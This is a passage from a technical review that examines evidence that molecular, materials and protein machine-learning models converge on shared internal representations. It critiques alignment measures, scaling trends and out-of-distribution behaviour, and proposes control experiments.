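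Sieben and Zimmermann used a linear fit to predict 217 computed molecular descriptors, such as measures of size and polarity, from the embeddings. The median variance explained across descriptors was 34 per cent for the untrained network and 59 per cent for a model trained to fill in hidden SMILES tokens. But training on English Wikipedia articles instead of SMILES recovered much of the gain in predicting molecular properties, particularly on two of the benchmarks. On two others, some of the gain appeared only with real SMILES. Their models have 41 million parameters, and they caution that much larger ones may behave differently. The same effect therefore needs to be ruled out for a 30-billion-parameter model, but it may not hold at that size.

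*Can Large Language Models Understand Molecules?* (2024) reports that LLaMA's embeddings of SMILES strings performed competitively with those of specialised models such as ChemBERTa. But in Sieben and Zimmermann's tests, a decision-tree method with standard chemical features beat the specialised string models on nearly all of 64 datasets, so the LLaMA result now looks like weaker evidence in favour of language models.

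### Chemistry in the training text

General language models have certainly seen SMILES. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025) infers this because GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-7B could write mostly valid SMILES without examples. The same models did worse with SELFIES, although both notations describe the same molecules. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, also found poor results with SELFIES and suspect that it is rare in public data. Performance thus seems to depend a good deal on familiarity with the notation.

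This explanation overlaps with the other two, because training text can teach spelling, chemistry or both. According to *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025), the largest collection of chemistry text, ChemPile, includes about five billion tokens of computed molecular features. A model trained on such text could learn to connect strings with properties. Learning to predict descriptors, which is similar, was the only kind of training that consistently helped in Sieben and Zimmermann's experiments, and it raised the explained variance to 82 per cent. It is unclear whether the three language models trained on anything similar, since Edamadaka and colleagues list the models' training data only as "Internet".

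Language models can evidently associate a compound with many correct facts and still fail to write down its structure. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, put 50 single-step questions to ten models, including the full DeepSeek R1 and a larger Qwen3. The models turned a compound's common name into the correct SMILES string in only 29.4 to 56.6 per cent of attempts. They did better at giving the systematic name (44.5 to 78.8 per cent), which chemists build from a molecule's structure by fixed rules. The reasoning models answered questions about properties correctly about 90 per cent of the time.

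These models read SMILES more easily than they write it. In Runcie and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 correctly converted 43.7 per cent of systematic names into SMILES, but 92.3 per cent of SMILES strings into explicit lists of atoms and bonds. The molecules were added to the PubChem database after GPT-5's release, so the model is less likely to have recalled them. The alignment test depends on reading, so the low writing scores in *ChemInsight* understate the relevant ability.

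However, GPT-5 could work through the problem before it answered. To count the bonds between two atoms, it used an average of 1,854 tokens with SMILES and 1,021 with the explicit list. Runcie and colleagues take this as a sign that the model must first reconstruct the molecular graph from the string. The alignment study used much smaller models and took their embeddings before they generated any tokens, so those embeddings may not contain the full graph.

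### Rewriting, renaming and counting

Because one molecule has many correct SMILES strings, researchers can change the characters and leave the chemistry alone. Toluene, a common solvent, shows how much the rewriting can change:

| Notation | Toluene | Change from the standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Standard form | Cc1ccccc1 | |
| Different starting atom | c1cccc(c1)C | New order and a pair of parentheses |
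| Kekulé form | CC1=CC=CC=C1 | Capitals for the ring atoms and three double-bond signs |
| Explicit hydrogens | [CH3][c]1[cH][cH][cH][cH][cH]1 | Square brackets and hydrogens at nearly every atom |

*Where to cut, how deep* (2026) measured what fraction of a molecule's tokens changes with each type of rewriting. Spelling out the hydrogens changed by far the largest fraction, and switching to another program's standard form changed the smallest. Researchers can therefore choose rewritings that mainly change the order of the tokens or mainly change which tokens appear.

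Specialised string models react strongly to such changes. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) broke MoLFormer's embeddings into simpler features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each embedding from a few active features. Valid but non-standard strings for a molecule disturbed the features more than invalid strings did, even though an invalid string describes no possible molecule. In the early layers, most of the strongly affected features tracked a token's position in the string. One, for example, responded less when the string began with N instead of C. The disturbance seemed to carry over into deeper layers, although these contained fewer position features.

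MoLFormer's embeddings appear to mix chemistry with spelling. Kenneth and colleagues also found features for atoms in particular chemical surroundings, and a linear model based on the extracted features beat computed descriptors on most of 21 tests of how the body handles drugs. Features active for both the standard and the non-standard string tended to have similar strengths in each, which suggests that they reflect structure. A similarity score cannot distinguish neighbours shared because of chemistry from those shared because of spelling.

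Training on varied strings may not give equivalent strings similar embeddings. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that a chemistry model's predictions became more consistent across equivalent strings after training on randomised SMILES. Sieben and Zimmermann tried similar training and still found very different embeddings for the same molecule. Both results can hold because a readout can learn to ignore differences in the embeddings that still affect similarity scores.

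General language models also lose accuracy when the same molecule is written as a different string. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), the o3-mini models' accuracy at finding the shortest path between two atoms fell by about 40 per cent with randomised strings. *MolecularIQ* (2026) found consistent losses with randomised and Kekulé strings, and even with different ring numbers, and concludes that models often memorise patterns of notation. Newer models may be more robust. GPT-5 solved 92.2 per cent of Runcie and colleagues' shortest-path questions from SMILES, though these were not the same questions that o3-mini answered.

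Edamadaka and colleagues could apply this control to their existing setup by giving the language model a randomly rewritten string for each molecule and comparing its embeddings with those of a potential, whose coordinates stay the same. If the alignment held up, the order of the characters could not explain it. If it collapsed, the original score would depend on the standard spelling. A comparison with MoLFormer would be less informative if its strings were rewritten too, because its own embeddings would also change.

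Rewriting a string from a different starting atom leaves most character counts intact, so it cannot rule out that a language model matches the potentials only by counting characters. To test for this, one can count how often each character and each pair of adjacent characters occurs in each string, then score those counts against the potentials as if they were an embedding. A language model would have to beat this score to provide evidence of anything beyond counting. Sieben and Zimmermann used such counts as a baseline in their editing test.

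Using chemical names as input would avoid SMILES, but systematic names would only partly solve the problem, because similar molecules also have similar names, as with methanol and ethanol. Common names such as quinine reveal much less about structure. If a language model grouped these names the way an interatomic potential groups the molecules, it would have to draw on what it had learned about the substances. The accuracy figures from *ChemInsight* suggest that this would work for some compounds and fail for many, so a low score would be hard to interpret, but a score well above chance would be the best evidence for chemical knowledge. The test would need a different dataset from QM9, because most QM9 molecules come from a computer-generated list of possible structures and have no common name.

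### Protein descriptions and protein structures

An experiment with names already exists for proteins. *Aligning Large Language Models and Geometric Deep Models for Protein Representation* (Shu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compared three general language models (Gemma2-2B and two sizes of LLaMa3.1) with four models that take protein structures as input. The models were trained separately and joined only afterwards. *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs* (2025) describes many systems that learn from proteins and text together, but any agreement in those systems could come from the joint training.

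The comparison used 20,000 entries from the Protein Data Bank. The structure models received the folded protein, and the language models received a short description listing the protein's identifier, name, organism, chains and number of amino acids. The descriptions left out the amino acid sequence because it is long and might add noise. The language models therefore could not work out the fold from the sequence and had to rely on what they had learned about the named protein.

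To compare the two kinds of embedding, Shu and colleagues sent each through a small network, called a projection head, into a common space. There they computed the cosine similarity between each structure and each description:

score = average cosine for matching pairs − average absolute cosine for mismatched pairs

A score of 1 means perfect matching. With untrained projection heads, all twelve pairs of models scored between −0.035 and 0. After the team trained the heads on 16,000 of the proteins, the best pair was ScanNet with the 70-billion-parameter LLaMa, which scored 0.39 on proteins held back for testing. With the same language model, GearNet reached 0.35, GVP reached only 0.14, and GAT stayed slightly below 0.

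The first result does not support Shu and colleagues' conclusion that the models have no meaningful alignment without training. Two models could arrange all proteins identically and still have cosines near 0 after their embeddings pass through random projection heads. Counting shared neighbours needs no projection and would have tested for alignment directly.

The scores after training have the opposite weakness, because the heads learned from matching pairs. The team split the Protein Data Bank's many repeated entries at random, so the heads could learn from some entries for a protein, such as human carbonic anhydrase, and then be tested on others. In a small comparison, ten frequently studied proteins aligned better than ten rare ones, as one would expect if repeated entries help. The descriptions also state the protein's length, and a structure model can easily encode size, so some of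 the matching may rely on length alone.

Larger language models had higher alignment scores with the three structure models other than GAT. For ScanNet, the score rose from 0.32 with Gemma2-2B to 0.39 with the largest LLaMa. But the embeddings also grew from 2,304 to 8,192 entries, which gives a linear projection head more features to use. A cleaner test would omit protein length from the descriptions, keep one protein from each family and compare the number of shared neighbours with a shuffled baseline.

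## Do better and larger models converge further?

Models converge if their alignment rises, and it may rise with accuracy or with the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in a network). When larger models are also more accurate, these two trends look the same. They can be told apart where a larger model is no more accurate than a smaller one, as has happened among protein language models and, to some extent, interatomic potentials.

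### Making energy errors comparable

Edamadaka and colleagues needed a single measure of error to relate alignment to accuracy across potentials trained on different versions of DFT. Most of the materials models were trained on data computed with either the Materials Project's settings or those of OMat24. Total energies from the two are not directly comparable, because each version assigns its own baseline energy to every element. A potential trained on one version would show large errors when tested against the other, even if it predicted every energy difference between crystals correctly.

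The team removed these baselines with a linear fit. For a structure x, let c be the list of how many atoms of each element it contains. The fit predicts the energy from this list alone:

E_lin(x) = w · c + b

The weights w amount to one typical energy per element. The team made one fit to the DFT energies and another to each model's predictions, subtracted each fit from the energies it described, and compared the remainders over N structures:

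ΔE_DFT(x) = E_DFT(x) − E_lin(x)

ΔE_f(x) = E_f(x) − E_lin,f(x)

error of model f = (1/N) Σ |ΔE_DFT(x) − ΔE_f(x)|

Suppose one version of DFT places every oxygen atom 0.7 electronvolts (eV) lower than another. A unit of titanium dioxide, which has two oxygen atoms, might then have an energy of −28.3 eV in the first version's labels and −26.9 eV in the second's. If fits based on atom counts predict −27.4 and −26.0 eV, subtracting these predictions removes the offset and leaves −0.9 eV in both cases, the part of the energy that atom counts cannot predict.

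The correction is lenient because it does not penalize a model that misjudges every oxygen atom by the same amount. It is also incomplete. Formation energies in OMat24 and the Materials Project differ by an average of 0.0135 eV per atom, even though formation energies already exclude the energies of the pure elements. The error formula uses the energy of the whole structure, so the gap for a crystal of 20 atoms would be about 0.27 eV if the fit absorbed none of it. Potentials trained on Materials Project data are therefore at a disadvantage when the labels come from OMat24.

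### Rising alignment with the best model

UMA Medium was the most accurate potential on 1,000 structures from OMat24. It has 1.4 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as any other potential in the study. Models with lower energy errors tended to have higher CKNNA with UMA Medium. The paper shows this in a scatter plot but gives no correlation coefficient in its text.

Some of this trend could come from the training data. Fifteen of the 34 potentials, including UMA Medium, were trained on OMat24. These models should predict OMat24 energies better than the rest, and Edamadaka and colleagues also found that models with the same training data resemble each other more. The plot may therefore partly separate models trained on OMat24 from those that were not.

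Trends within a model family avoid this problem. EquiformerV2 (EqV2) comes in three sizes trained on OMat24 alone and three trained on OMat24 and two other materials datasets. The team reports that in both series, the larger and more accurate models were closer to UMA Medium. This is better evidence than the overall trend, but each series has only three models, which would fall in this order by chance one time in six. Size and accuracy also rise together in both series, so neither series can show which of the two matters.

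The trend was similar for the small molecules in QM9, but towards a different model. The most accurate potential there was a conservative Orb V3 model with 25.5 million parameters, trained only on inorganic crystals. It was more accurate than UMA Medium, which has 55 times as many parameters and whose training data also included molecules from OMol25.

This ranking is less strange than it looks, because the energies in QM9 come from B3LYP, a version of DFT that none of the potentials was trained on. Each error on QM9 therefore combines the model's own error with the difference between B3LYP and the version of DFT it was trained on. A potential that perfectly reproduced a more accurate version of DFT could still rank below one whose errors happened to bring it closer to B3LYP.

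The trend on OMat24 deserves more weight than the trend on QM9, which has two weaknesses that the OMat24 trend doesn't share. The team measured the QM9 trend with distance correlation, which can also rise when embeddings spread over more directions. Most of the potentials also had little or no training on molecules like those in QM9, so their agreement may partly reflect information that they all miss.

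### One reference model and one endpoint

Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that potentials increasingly converge towards "a single, unified representation". Rising similarity to one reference model is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because two models can both resemble a third without resembling each other much. Suppose that two potentials each share 15 of a crystal's 25 nearest neighbours with UMA Medium. They may share as few as five with each other, since 15 + 15 − 25 = 5. If two models both have a neighbour overlap of s with the reference, their overlap with each other can be as low as 2s − 1, or 0 if s is 0.5 or less. This bound applies only roughly to CKNNA, which weights the shared neighbours, but there too, similarity to the reference guarantees similarity between the other models only when the scores are high.

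Choosing the most accurate model as the reference also biases the plot toward showing that alignment rises with accuracy. Close relatives of the best model tend to be accurate too, and they tend to have similar embeddings because they share its design or data. They would appear as accurate and well aligned even if unrelated models were developing different representations.

A trend among the 34 potentials largely describes what materials models have in common, because 28 of them trained only on three collections of inorganic materials. Three others, the MACE-OFF models, trained only on small organic molecules. A set this lopsided could appear to converge even if there were two equally good ways to represent molecules. If thirty models moved toward the first as they improved and three moved toward the second, the best model would probably belong to the larger group, and the plot would show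 a clear trend with a few exceptions.

A fairer test would group the models by accuracy and average the alignment over all pairs in each group, as Huh and colleagues did for vision models. On OMat24, the accurate potentials aligned closely with one another, while the inaccurate ones did not. This comparison is close to such a test and doesn't depend on UMA Medium as a reference. It is the study's best evidence that models converge as they become more accurate, although the accurate potentials may be alike because they share training data.

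The reference model changes between datasets, with UMA Medium leading on OMat24 and an Orb V3 model leading on QM9. This also complicates the case for a single endpoint but does not rule it out, because both models could lie near the same endpoint if they are close to each other on both datasets. The QM9 results give some sign of this, since the team counts UMA among the accurate models from which MACE-OFF differs. However, the team ran UMA with its materials setting on OMat24 and its molecular setting on QM9, so even UMA did not process the two datasets in the same way. A direct test would compare the alignment between UMA Medium and the best Orb V3 model on each dataset with the alignment between their less accurate relatives.

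### The MACE-OFF exception

One MACE-OFF model predicts QM9 energies accurately, but its embeddings align only weakly with those of Orb V3, UMA and the other accurate potentials. This is evidence against the idea that accuracy leads to one representation.

Edamadaka and colleagues reply that MACE-OFF is at a local optimum, a representation that works for molecules like those in QM9 but does not carry over to others. They think Orb V3 is near a global optimum that other models approach. As evidence, they cite Orb V3's substantially better performance on GMTKN55, a broad benchmark of reaction energies, reaction barriers and weak interactions between molecules. They give no figures, but refer to the website of Rowan, a chemistry software company.

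The team proposes that an accurate model that aligns weakly with other accurate models is probably overfitted. On its own, this rule would make the argument circular, because every accurate but unusual model would count as flawed and none could be evidence against convergence. GMTKN55, an outside benchmark, makes the claim testable.

Still, either of two other differences could lower MACE-OFF's accuracy on GMTKN55, even if it represents organic molecules well. MACE-OFF is designed for organic molecules, while GMTKN55 covers main-group chemistry more generally. Orb V3 also has at least five times as many parameters. Comparing the models only on the benchmark's organic molecules would remove the first difference.

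Training the MACE architecture on broader molecular data, such as OMol25, would be a more direct test. If the team is right, the model's embeddings of QM9 molecules should move towards those of Orb V3 as its results on GMTKN55 improve. If the results improved but the embeddings did not move, there would be at least two good representations of small molecules. For now, MACE-OFF is one exception with a plausible but thinly documented explanation, and the case that models converge on a single representation of QM9 molecules depends on it.

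### Small and large members of a family

The trend with size alone appears to be weak among potentials. Edamadaka and colleagues observe that models from one family have similar embeddings and only slightly different accuracy, even when their sizes differ greatly. They see this as an argument for distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one. Size can therefore add little to the alignment within a family, because the smallest models already resemble the largest. This is compatible with the EqV2 models moving closer to UMA Medium as they grow, as long as the change is small.

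Alignment can also vary a good deal among models of nearly the same size. All nine Orb V3 models have between 25.5 and 25.7 million parameters, yet on QM9 the conservative ones align much more closely with MACE and EqV2 than the direct ones do. The conservative models were trained with a penalty that encourages rotational symmetry, which the team credits for the difference.

The study doesn't plot alignment against parameter count, and its list of models would not support a precise analysis. It gives 3.8 million parameters for the small MACE model trained on Materials Project data but only 1.4 million for the medium one. The medium model's figure is identical to that of the medium MACE-OFF, so it may be a copying error.

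The study includes only one size of each string-based model, so it cannot show a size trend for them. The largest, ChemGPT, has 1.2 billion parameters, about 26 times as many as MoLFormer, but of these models MoLFormer aligned best with the Orb potentials. The two models also differ in notation and training task, so this only hints that size is not the main factor.

### Protein models and the limits of size

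Protein language models come in a much wider range of sizes. Researchers disagree about whether the largest ones are better, and the answer depends on the measure of performance.

Larger protein language models generally predict amino acids better, as measured by training loss. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes a close power-law relationship between loss and scale, and argues that even heavily trained models are still undertrained. However, Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, found diminishing returns as models grew and a plateau in the loss.

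Fitness prediction gives a different picture. In a deep mutational scan, researchers make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one works, for example how stable it is or how fast cells that depend on it grow. A language model can rank the variants without seeing any of these measurements. For a single mutation, the score is:

score = ln P(new amino acid) − ln P(original amino acid)

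A strongly negative score means the model assigns the change a low probability in a natural protein, so the mutation is probably harmful. Researchers then compute the rank correlation between the scores and the measurements.

Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025), in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference*, applied this test to 217 scans and found that ESM2's average performance declined beyond 650 million parameters. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, describe the same pattern in three families:

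| Family | Better at predicting fitness | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million and 3 billion parameters | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 and 3 billion | 10 and 46 billion |

Both teams trace the decline to the probability that a model gives to the original, unmutated protein. A model that has learned nothing about a protein might give each of the 20 amino acids a probability of 0.05 at every position, so every mutation scores ln(0.05 / 0.05) = 0. An overconfident model might give the original amino acid a probability of 0.999 everywhere and divide the rest equally among the other 19, so every mutation scores about −9.9. Neither model's scores separate harmful mutations from harmless ones. According to Hou and colleagues, who analysed 154 scans, ESM2's predictions are best when the original amino acids have a typical probability of about 0.3.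 With larger models, more proteins exceed this level.

The human protein PTEN shows how large the effect can be. About a fifth of its mutations are clearly harmful in experiments. The ESM2 model with 150 million parameters reproduced this division, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.55 with measured cell growth. The correlation was below 0.3 for both the smallest model (8 million parameters) and the largest (15 billion).

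Large models are not worse for all proteins. Hou and colleagues found that ESM2 predicts well where its probabilities match the evolutionary record of a protein's relatives. The 15-billion-parameter model averaged 0.47 on the 69 scans where the match was close and 0.23 on the 34 where it was poor. For comparison, counting how often each amino acid occurs at each position among a protein's relatives gave 0.36 over all 154 scans. Larger models also still do better on viral proteins, which are rare in the training data and therefore get fairly low probabilities even from large models.

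The decline may also come from how researchers read predictions out of the models. Pugh et al. (2025), in *From Likelihood to Fitness*, averaged the scores over related sequences to reduce the effects of shared ancestry and uneven sampling. With this correction, which requires no retraining, the largest models became the most accurate. So the large models must hold useful information that the standard score obscures. But the notes *protein lms* (2026) describe another method, which adjusts ESM2's embeddings to match statistics from related sequences, and its results still peaked at 650 million parameters.

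The results most relevant to embeddings come from Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025), in *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*. They averaged each model's last hidden layer over the residues, as Edamadaka and colleagues did, then fitted a regression to predict measured properties. Larger models tended to do better, but the gains were moderate or small. Across 36 mutational scans, the ESM2 model with 150 million parameters slightly outperformed the one with 3 billion. In the newer ESM C family, the model with 6 billion parameters had only a minor advantage over the one with 600 million, and all the ESM C models beat the largest ESM2.

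The benefit of size still levelled off at around 650 million parameters when each network was trained further on the measurements. Dataset size may partly explain this. Vieira and colleagues suggest that it takes at least about 10,000 measurements to exploit the longer embeddings of the largest models.

Some developers argue that better data can replace size. *Protein Language Models: Is Scaling Necessary?* introduces AMPLIFY, a model trained on more carefully selected sequences. The paper argues that scaling assumes the databases represent protein fitness accurately, and that this assumption is probably false. *Is Bigger Always Better?*, an article from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that helped develop AMPLIFY, reports that the 350-million-parameter version beats ESM2 on some tasks with 43 times fewer parameters. In Vieira and colleagues' tests, however, the AMPLIFY models did not perform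 strongly overall.

More data doesn't guarantee steady progress either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) trained AMPLIFY models on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Fitness prediction improved over the period, though not every year, and showed no sign of reaching a limit.

Size has clearer benefits for designing proteins. Bhatnagar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, trained ProGen3 models with up to 46 billion parameters and tested the generated proteins in the laboratory. Larger models produced viable proteins from a much wider range of families. Their fitness predictions also improved more after further training on laboratory data, although without that training the 46-billion-parameter model was worse at predicting fitness than the smaller ones.

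### Alignment beyond the peak

If alignment follows accuracy on a task, it should stop rising when accuracy does. Edamadaka and colleagues do not relate the alignment of protein models to any measure of accuracy. Their three ESM2 models have 8, 150 and 650 million parameters, and average fitness prediction is best at 650 million. Gordon and colleagues and Hou and colleagues tested larger models for accuracy, not alignment. These studies therefore leave open whether the embeddings keep converging beyond 650 million parameters.

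The closest results concern the models' output probabilities. Hou and colleagues compared general models, trained on proteins of every kind, with family-specific models, each fitted to the relatives of a single protein. The general models largely agreed with one another about which residues are probable within a protein and which whole proteins are probable. The family-specific models also agreed among themselves. The two groups agreed with each other only about residues. Their probabilities for whole proteins were uncorrelated, and those from the family-specific models predicted fitness better.

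The general models thus tend to assign high probability to the same proteins, in a pattern that does not match the evolutionary record of the individual families. Part of this similarity may come from the databases, since proteins with more relatives in ESM2's training data tend to receive higher probabilities. The result concerns output probabilities rather than embeddings, but it shows that protein models can produce similar outputs that do not reflect the biology correctly.

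Even nearly identical models can disagree. ESM1v, an earlier design, exists in five copies that differ only in the random choices made during training. For about 10 per cent of the proteins, the average negative log-probability per residue differed by more than 0.5 between copies. The largest gap was for the protein Mafg, at 1.1 in one copy and 2.3 in another, which corresponds to typical probabilities of 0.33 and 0.10. Hou and colleagues infer that the copies reached different local minima. Comparing the embeddings of such copies would give a useful baseline, because models with different designs are unlikely to align better than copies of the same model.

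*Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) presents a way for ESM models to learn from one another and so predict the effects of mutations more accurately. To the extent that pooling their knowledge improves the predictions, the original models had not all learned the same things.

A direct test could count how many neighbours the ESM2 models with 650 million, 3 billion and 15 billion parameters each share with ProteinMPNN, using one protein from each family. Researchers would first need to choose a measure of accuracy, because it affects which model ranks best. Huh and colleagues ranked language models by how well they predicted text, and by the equivalent standard the 15-billion-parameter model is the best ESM2 model. But it is worse at predicting fitness than a model with about 4 per cent of its parameters.

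If alignment with ProteinMPNN kept rising up to 15 billion parameters, it would be following model size or training loss, and greater alignment would not indicate better fitness predictions. If alignment peaked near 650 million parameters, it would rise and fall with fitness prediction. That would tie convergence to accuracy more firmly than the EqV2 series does, because the more accurate EqV2 model is always also the larger one.

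## What happens on unfamiliar molecules and materials

The accurate potentials resembled one another on OMat24, whose crystals are much like those most of them had trained on. Edamadaka and colleagues also ran the potentials on OMol25. Its molecules are unlike the training data (out-of-distribution) for most of the models, since 28 of the 34 had trained only on inorganic materials. If the accurate models had learned a general description of matter, they should have kept agreeing and predicting well. The team reports that nearly all of them performed poorly, while their agreement rose by some measures and fell by another.

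### Signs that OMol25 is unfamiliar

The team first mapped the embeddings of 15,000 structures from each of four datasets, two of crystals (OMat24 and sAlex) and two of molecules (QM9 and OMol25). They used UMAP, which reduces long embeddings to two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. In several models, the molecules lay far outside the region of the crystals. Li and Walsh, who tried UMAP on similar embeddings, warn that it distorts the overall geometry. The gap therefore shows that a model separates molecules from crystals, but not how far apart it places them. It doesn't prove unfamiliarity either, because a model trained on both would probably separate them too.

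The energy errors are more direct evidence. The team took 150,000 structures from each of OMat24 and OMol25, embedded them with a conservative Orb V3 model trained on OMat24, and coloured each point by the error in its predicted energy. The errors were low in the OMat24 cluster and higher among the OMol25 molecules beyond its edge. Unfamiliarity may not explain all of this increase. The OMol25 labels come from a more elaborate version of DFT than the OMat24 labels, so even a model that reproduced the OMat24 version perfectly would have errors on OMol25. Errors in total energy also tend to grow with the number of atoms, and some OMol25 molecules have 350.

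### Two patterns of failure

The inaccurate potentials represented the familiar crystals differently from one another. Edamadaka and colleagues describe these models as stuck in separate local optima, each with its own representation that does not carry over to other models. Training data affected these representations more than architecture did. For example, eSEN models trained on OMat24 aligned more closely with EqV2 models trained on OMat24 than with eSEN models trained on Materials Project data.

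On OMol25, by contrast, most pairs of potentials had a low information imbalance in both directions, which Edamadaka and colleagues interpret as nearly identical information. The potentials also grouped by architecture instead of by training data. They conclude that the embeddings collapse onto "architecture-specific manifolds" that miss key features of large, complex molecules.

In the full paper, the potentials aligned less on OMol25 than on OMat24 when measured by CKNNA, which compares close neighbours, but more when measured by distance correlation and information imbalance. The workshop versions of the study stated without qualification that models align more strongly out-of-distribution.

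### How missing information can produce agreement

Suppose two potentials represent a molecule only by how many atoms of each element it contains. Each would give ethanol and dimethyl ether the same embedding, since both are C₂H₆O. Ethanol is more stable by about 0.5 eV, so the best either model can do is predict the midpoint of their energies for both molecules. The two models would agree perfectly because they lack the same information, and every prediction would be wrong by about 0.25 eV.

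Real networks would not give isomers (different molecules with the same formula) identical embeddings. Suppose instead that 50,000 molecules have 100 different formulas, with 500 molecules for each. Both models place the formulas far apart and in the same arrangement, but each scatters the 500 isomers around their formula's position in its own random way. The scores would be roughly as follows:

| Measure | Unrelated models | Models that share only the formula | Identical models |
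|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 25 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Information imbalance | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| Distance correlation | near the chance baseline | close to 1 | 1 |

Each molecule's 25 nearest neighbours are a random draw from its 499 isomers, so the two models share about 5 per cent of them. The nearest neighbour in one model ranks about 250th in the other, which gives an information imbalance of 2 × 250 / 50,000 = 0.01. By that measure and by distance correlation, the models look almost identical, although neither contains any information about structure. Only the neighbour overlap shows how little they share. Agreement on OMol25 is similarly high globally and lower locally.

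The example can also explain why models group by architecture. In a real network, the scatter depends partly on how the network combines the distances and angles between atoms, so two MACE models might scatter isomers in similar ways even if neither way is chemically useful. Work on vision models suggests that alignment does not require much knowledge of the task. *Bridging Critical Gaps* (2025) found that nearly all of the eventual alignment appears within the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levels off, and attributes it largely to input statistics and architecture.

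Language models can also share errors. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal picture of matter* reports that models often give the same wrong answers to the hardest questions on SDE, a benchmark for scientific research. The best models agreed most, so high accuracy on the whole benchmark did not prevent shared errors.

### Whether the embeddings collapse

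Li and Walsh observed a literal collapse of embeddings when they fine-tuned a MACE model (trained it further) on data about copper. The embeddings of gold atoms, which were absent from these data, moved towards the origin, where every entry is 0. The model then wrongly predicted that two gold atoms repel each other. Multi-head fine-tuning, which gives the new data its own readout, kept the gold embeddings near their old positions and preserved the correct forces.

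The intrinsic dimension of the OMol25 embeddings shows no such shrinkage. It is about 10, the same as for OMat24 and twice the value for QM9. If the embeddings had lost most of their variation, fewer variables should have been enough to describe them. But the estimate relies on close neighbours, and random scatter among isomers can produce a value of 10 as easily as chemical detail can. The result is evidence against a collapse in shape, but it does not show that the embeddings contain useful information.

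Averaging over atoms may account for some of the lost detail. If a change to a molecule shifts one atom's embedding by a distance of 1 and leaves the others alone, the average moves by 0.11 in a molecule of nine atoms but by only 0.003 in one of 350. The neighbouring atoms' embeddings shift too, but the average still moves less in the larger molecule. Large molecules with similar composition and bonds could therefore have similar averaged embeddings even if the model distinguishes their atoms well. Li and Walsh suspect a similar effect in their comparison of two forms of titanium dioxide. Comparing individual atoms on OMol25 would show how much of the agreement remains without averaging.

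The breadth of OMol25 may also raise the global scores, because it includes molecules as different as metal complexes and protein fragments, which almost any two models would place far apart. Edamadaka and colleagues compare one varied set of molecules with one varied set of crystals, so it is hard to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of each set's spread.

Noise is a simpler explanation for the lower local scores. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compares language models with text-embedding models and finds that alignment is lower for rarer words. The results are consistent with noise that grows as 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have about ten times the noise. The paper states that "we can hardly expect any non-trivial alignment" for inputs far from the training data.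 This account fits the lower CKNNA on OMol25, but it fits the higher global scores only if coarse features such as composition remain clear despite the noise.

### Missing information or a poor readout

Other studies confirm that potentials often fail outside their training data. In *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) asked whether potentials learn how molecular fragments combine or only interpolate between training examples. Errors on unfamiliar molecules were often ten times those on familiar ones, even for foundation models pre-trained on millions of molecules.

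High errors do not show that the embeddings lack information, however, because the errors may come from the readout. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a systematic softening outside the training domain. The predicted potential energy surface, which gives the energy of every arrangement of the atoms, is too flat, so the predicted forces tend to be too weak. Suppose two potentials both predicted every force 20 per cent too low. They would make the same errors, but multiplying their predictions by 1.25 would correct both. Models can therefore make the same errors even when their embeddings contain all the information needed for correct predictions.

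Chorna and colleagues tested more directly what the embeddings contain. Using organic structures from the MAD dataset, they compared MACE-MP-0b3, trained on inorganic materials, with MACE-OFF, trained on organic molecules. A linear map from the materials model's embeddings reproduced those of MACE-OFF with an error of 0.02, leaving 0.04 per cent of the variance unexplained. The reverse map had an error of 0.36, leaving about 13 per cent unexplained. On these structures, the materials model's embeddings contained nearly all the information in MACE-OFF's, as well as some that MACE-OFF's lacked.

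This is the best evidence against a general loss of information about molecules, but the two models share an architecture, and a feature with very little variance could still matter for the energy. OMol25 also includes molecules, such as large metal complexes, that may be much harder than the organic structures in this test.

Fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. According to *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), researchers frequently fine-tune general-purpose potentials to make them accurate enough for a particular system, often with little data. Chorna and colleagues fine-tuned PET-MAD on 4,088 structures of lithium thiophosphate, a material for solid battery electrolytes. They tried four fine-tuning methods, and with each one the original and fine-tuned embeddings could be reconstructed from each other almost perfectly. The fine-tuned embeddings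 therefore contained little information that the original ones lacked. Lithium thiophosphate is probably an easier test than OMol25, because PET-MAD had been trained on a deliberately diverse set of structures.

Edamadaka and colleagues themselves cite *Leveraging neural network interatomic potentials for a foundation model of chemistry* (Kim, Park and Li, 2025) as evidence that embeddings from potentials help predict electronic structure and excited states outside the training domain. Researchers could run the same kind of test on OMol25 by freezing each potential, fitting a new readout to its embeddings of some OMol25 molecules, and predicting the energies of the rest. If the errors remained high even with a flexible readout and plenty of data, the embeddings would probably lack the necessary information. If the errors fell sharply, the embeddings would contain that information, and it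 would be inaccurate to say they had collapsed.

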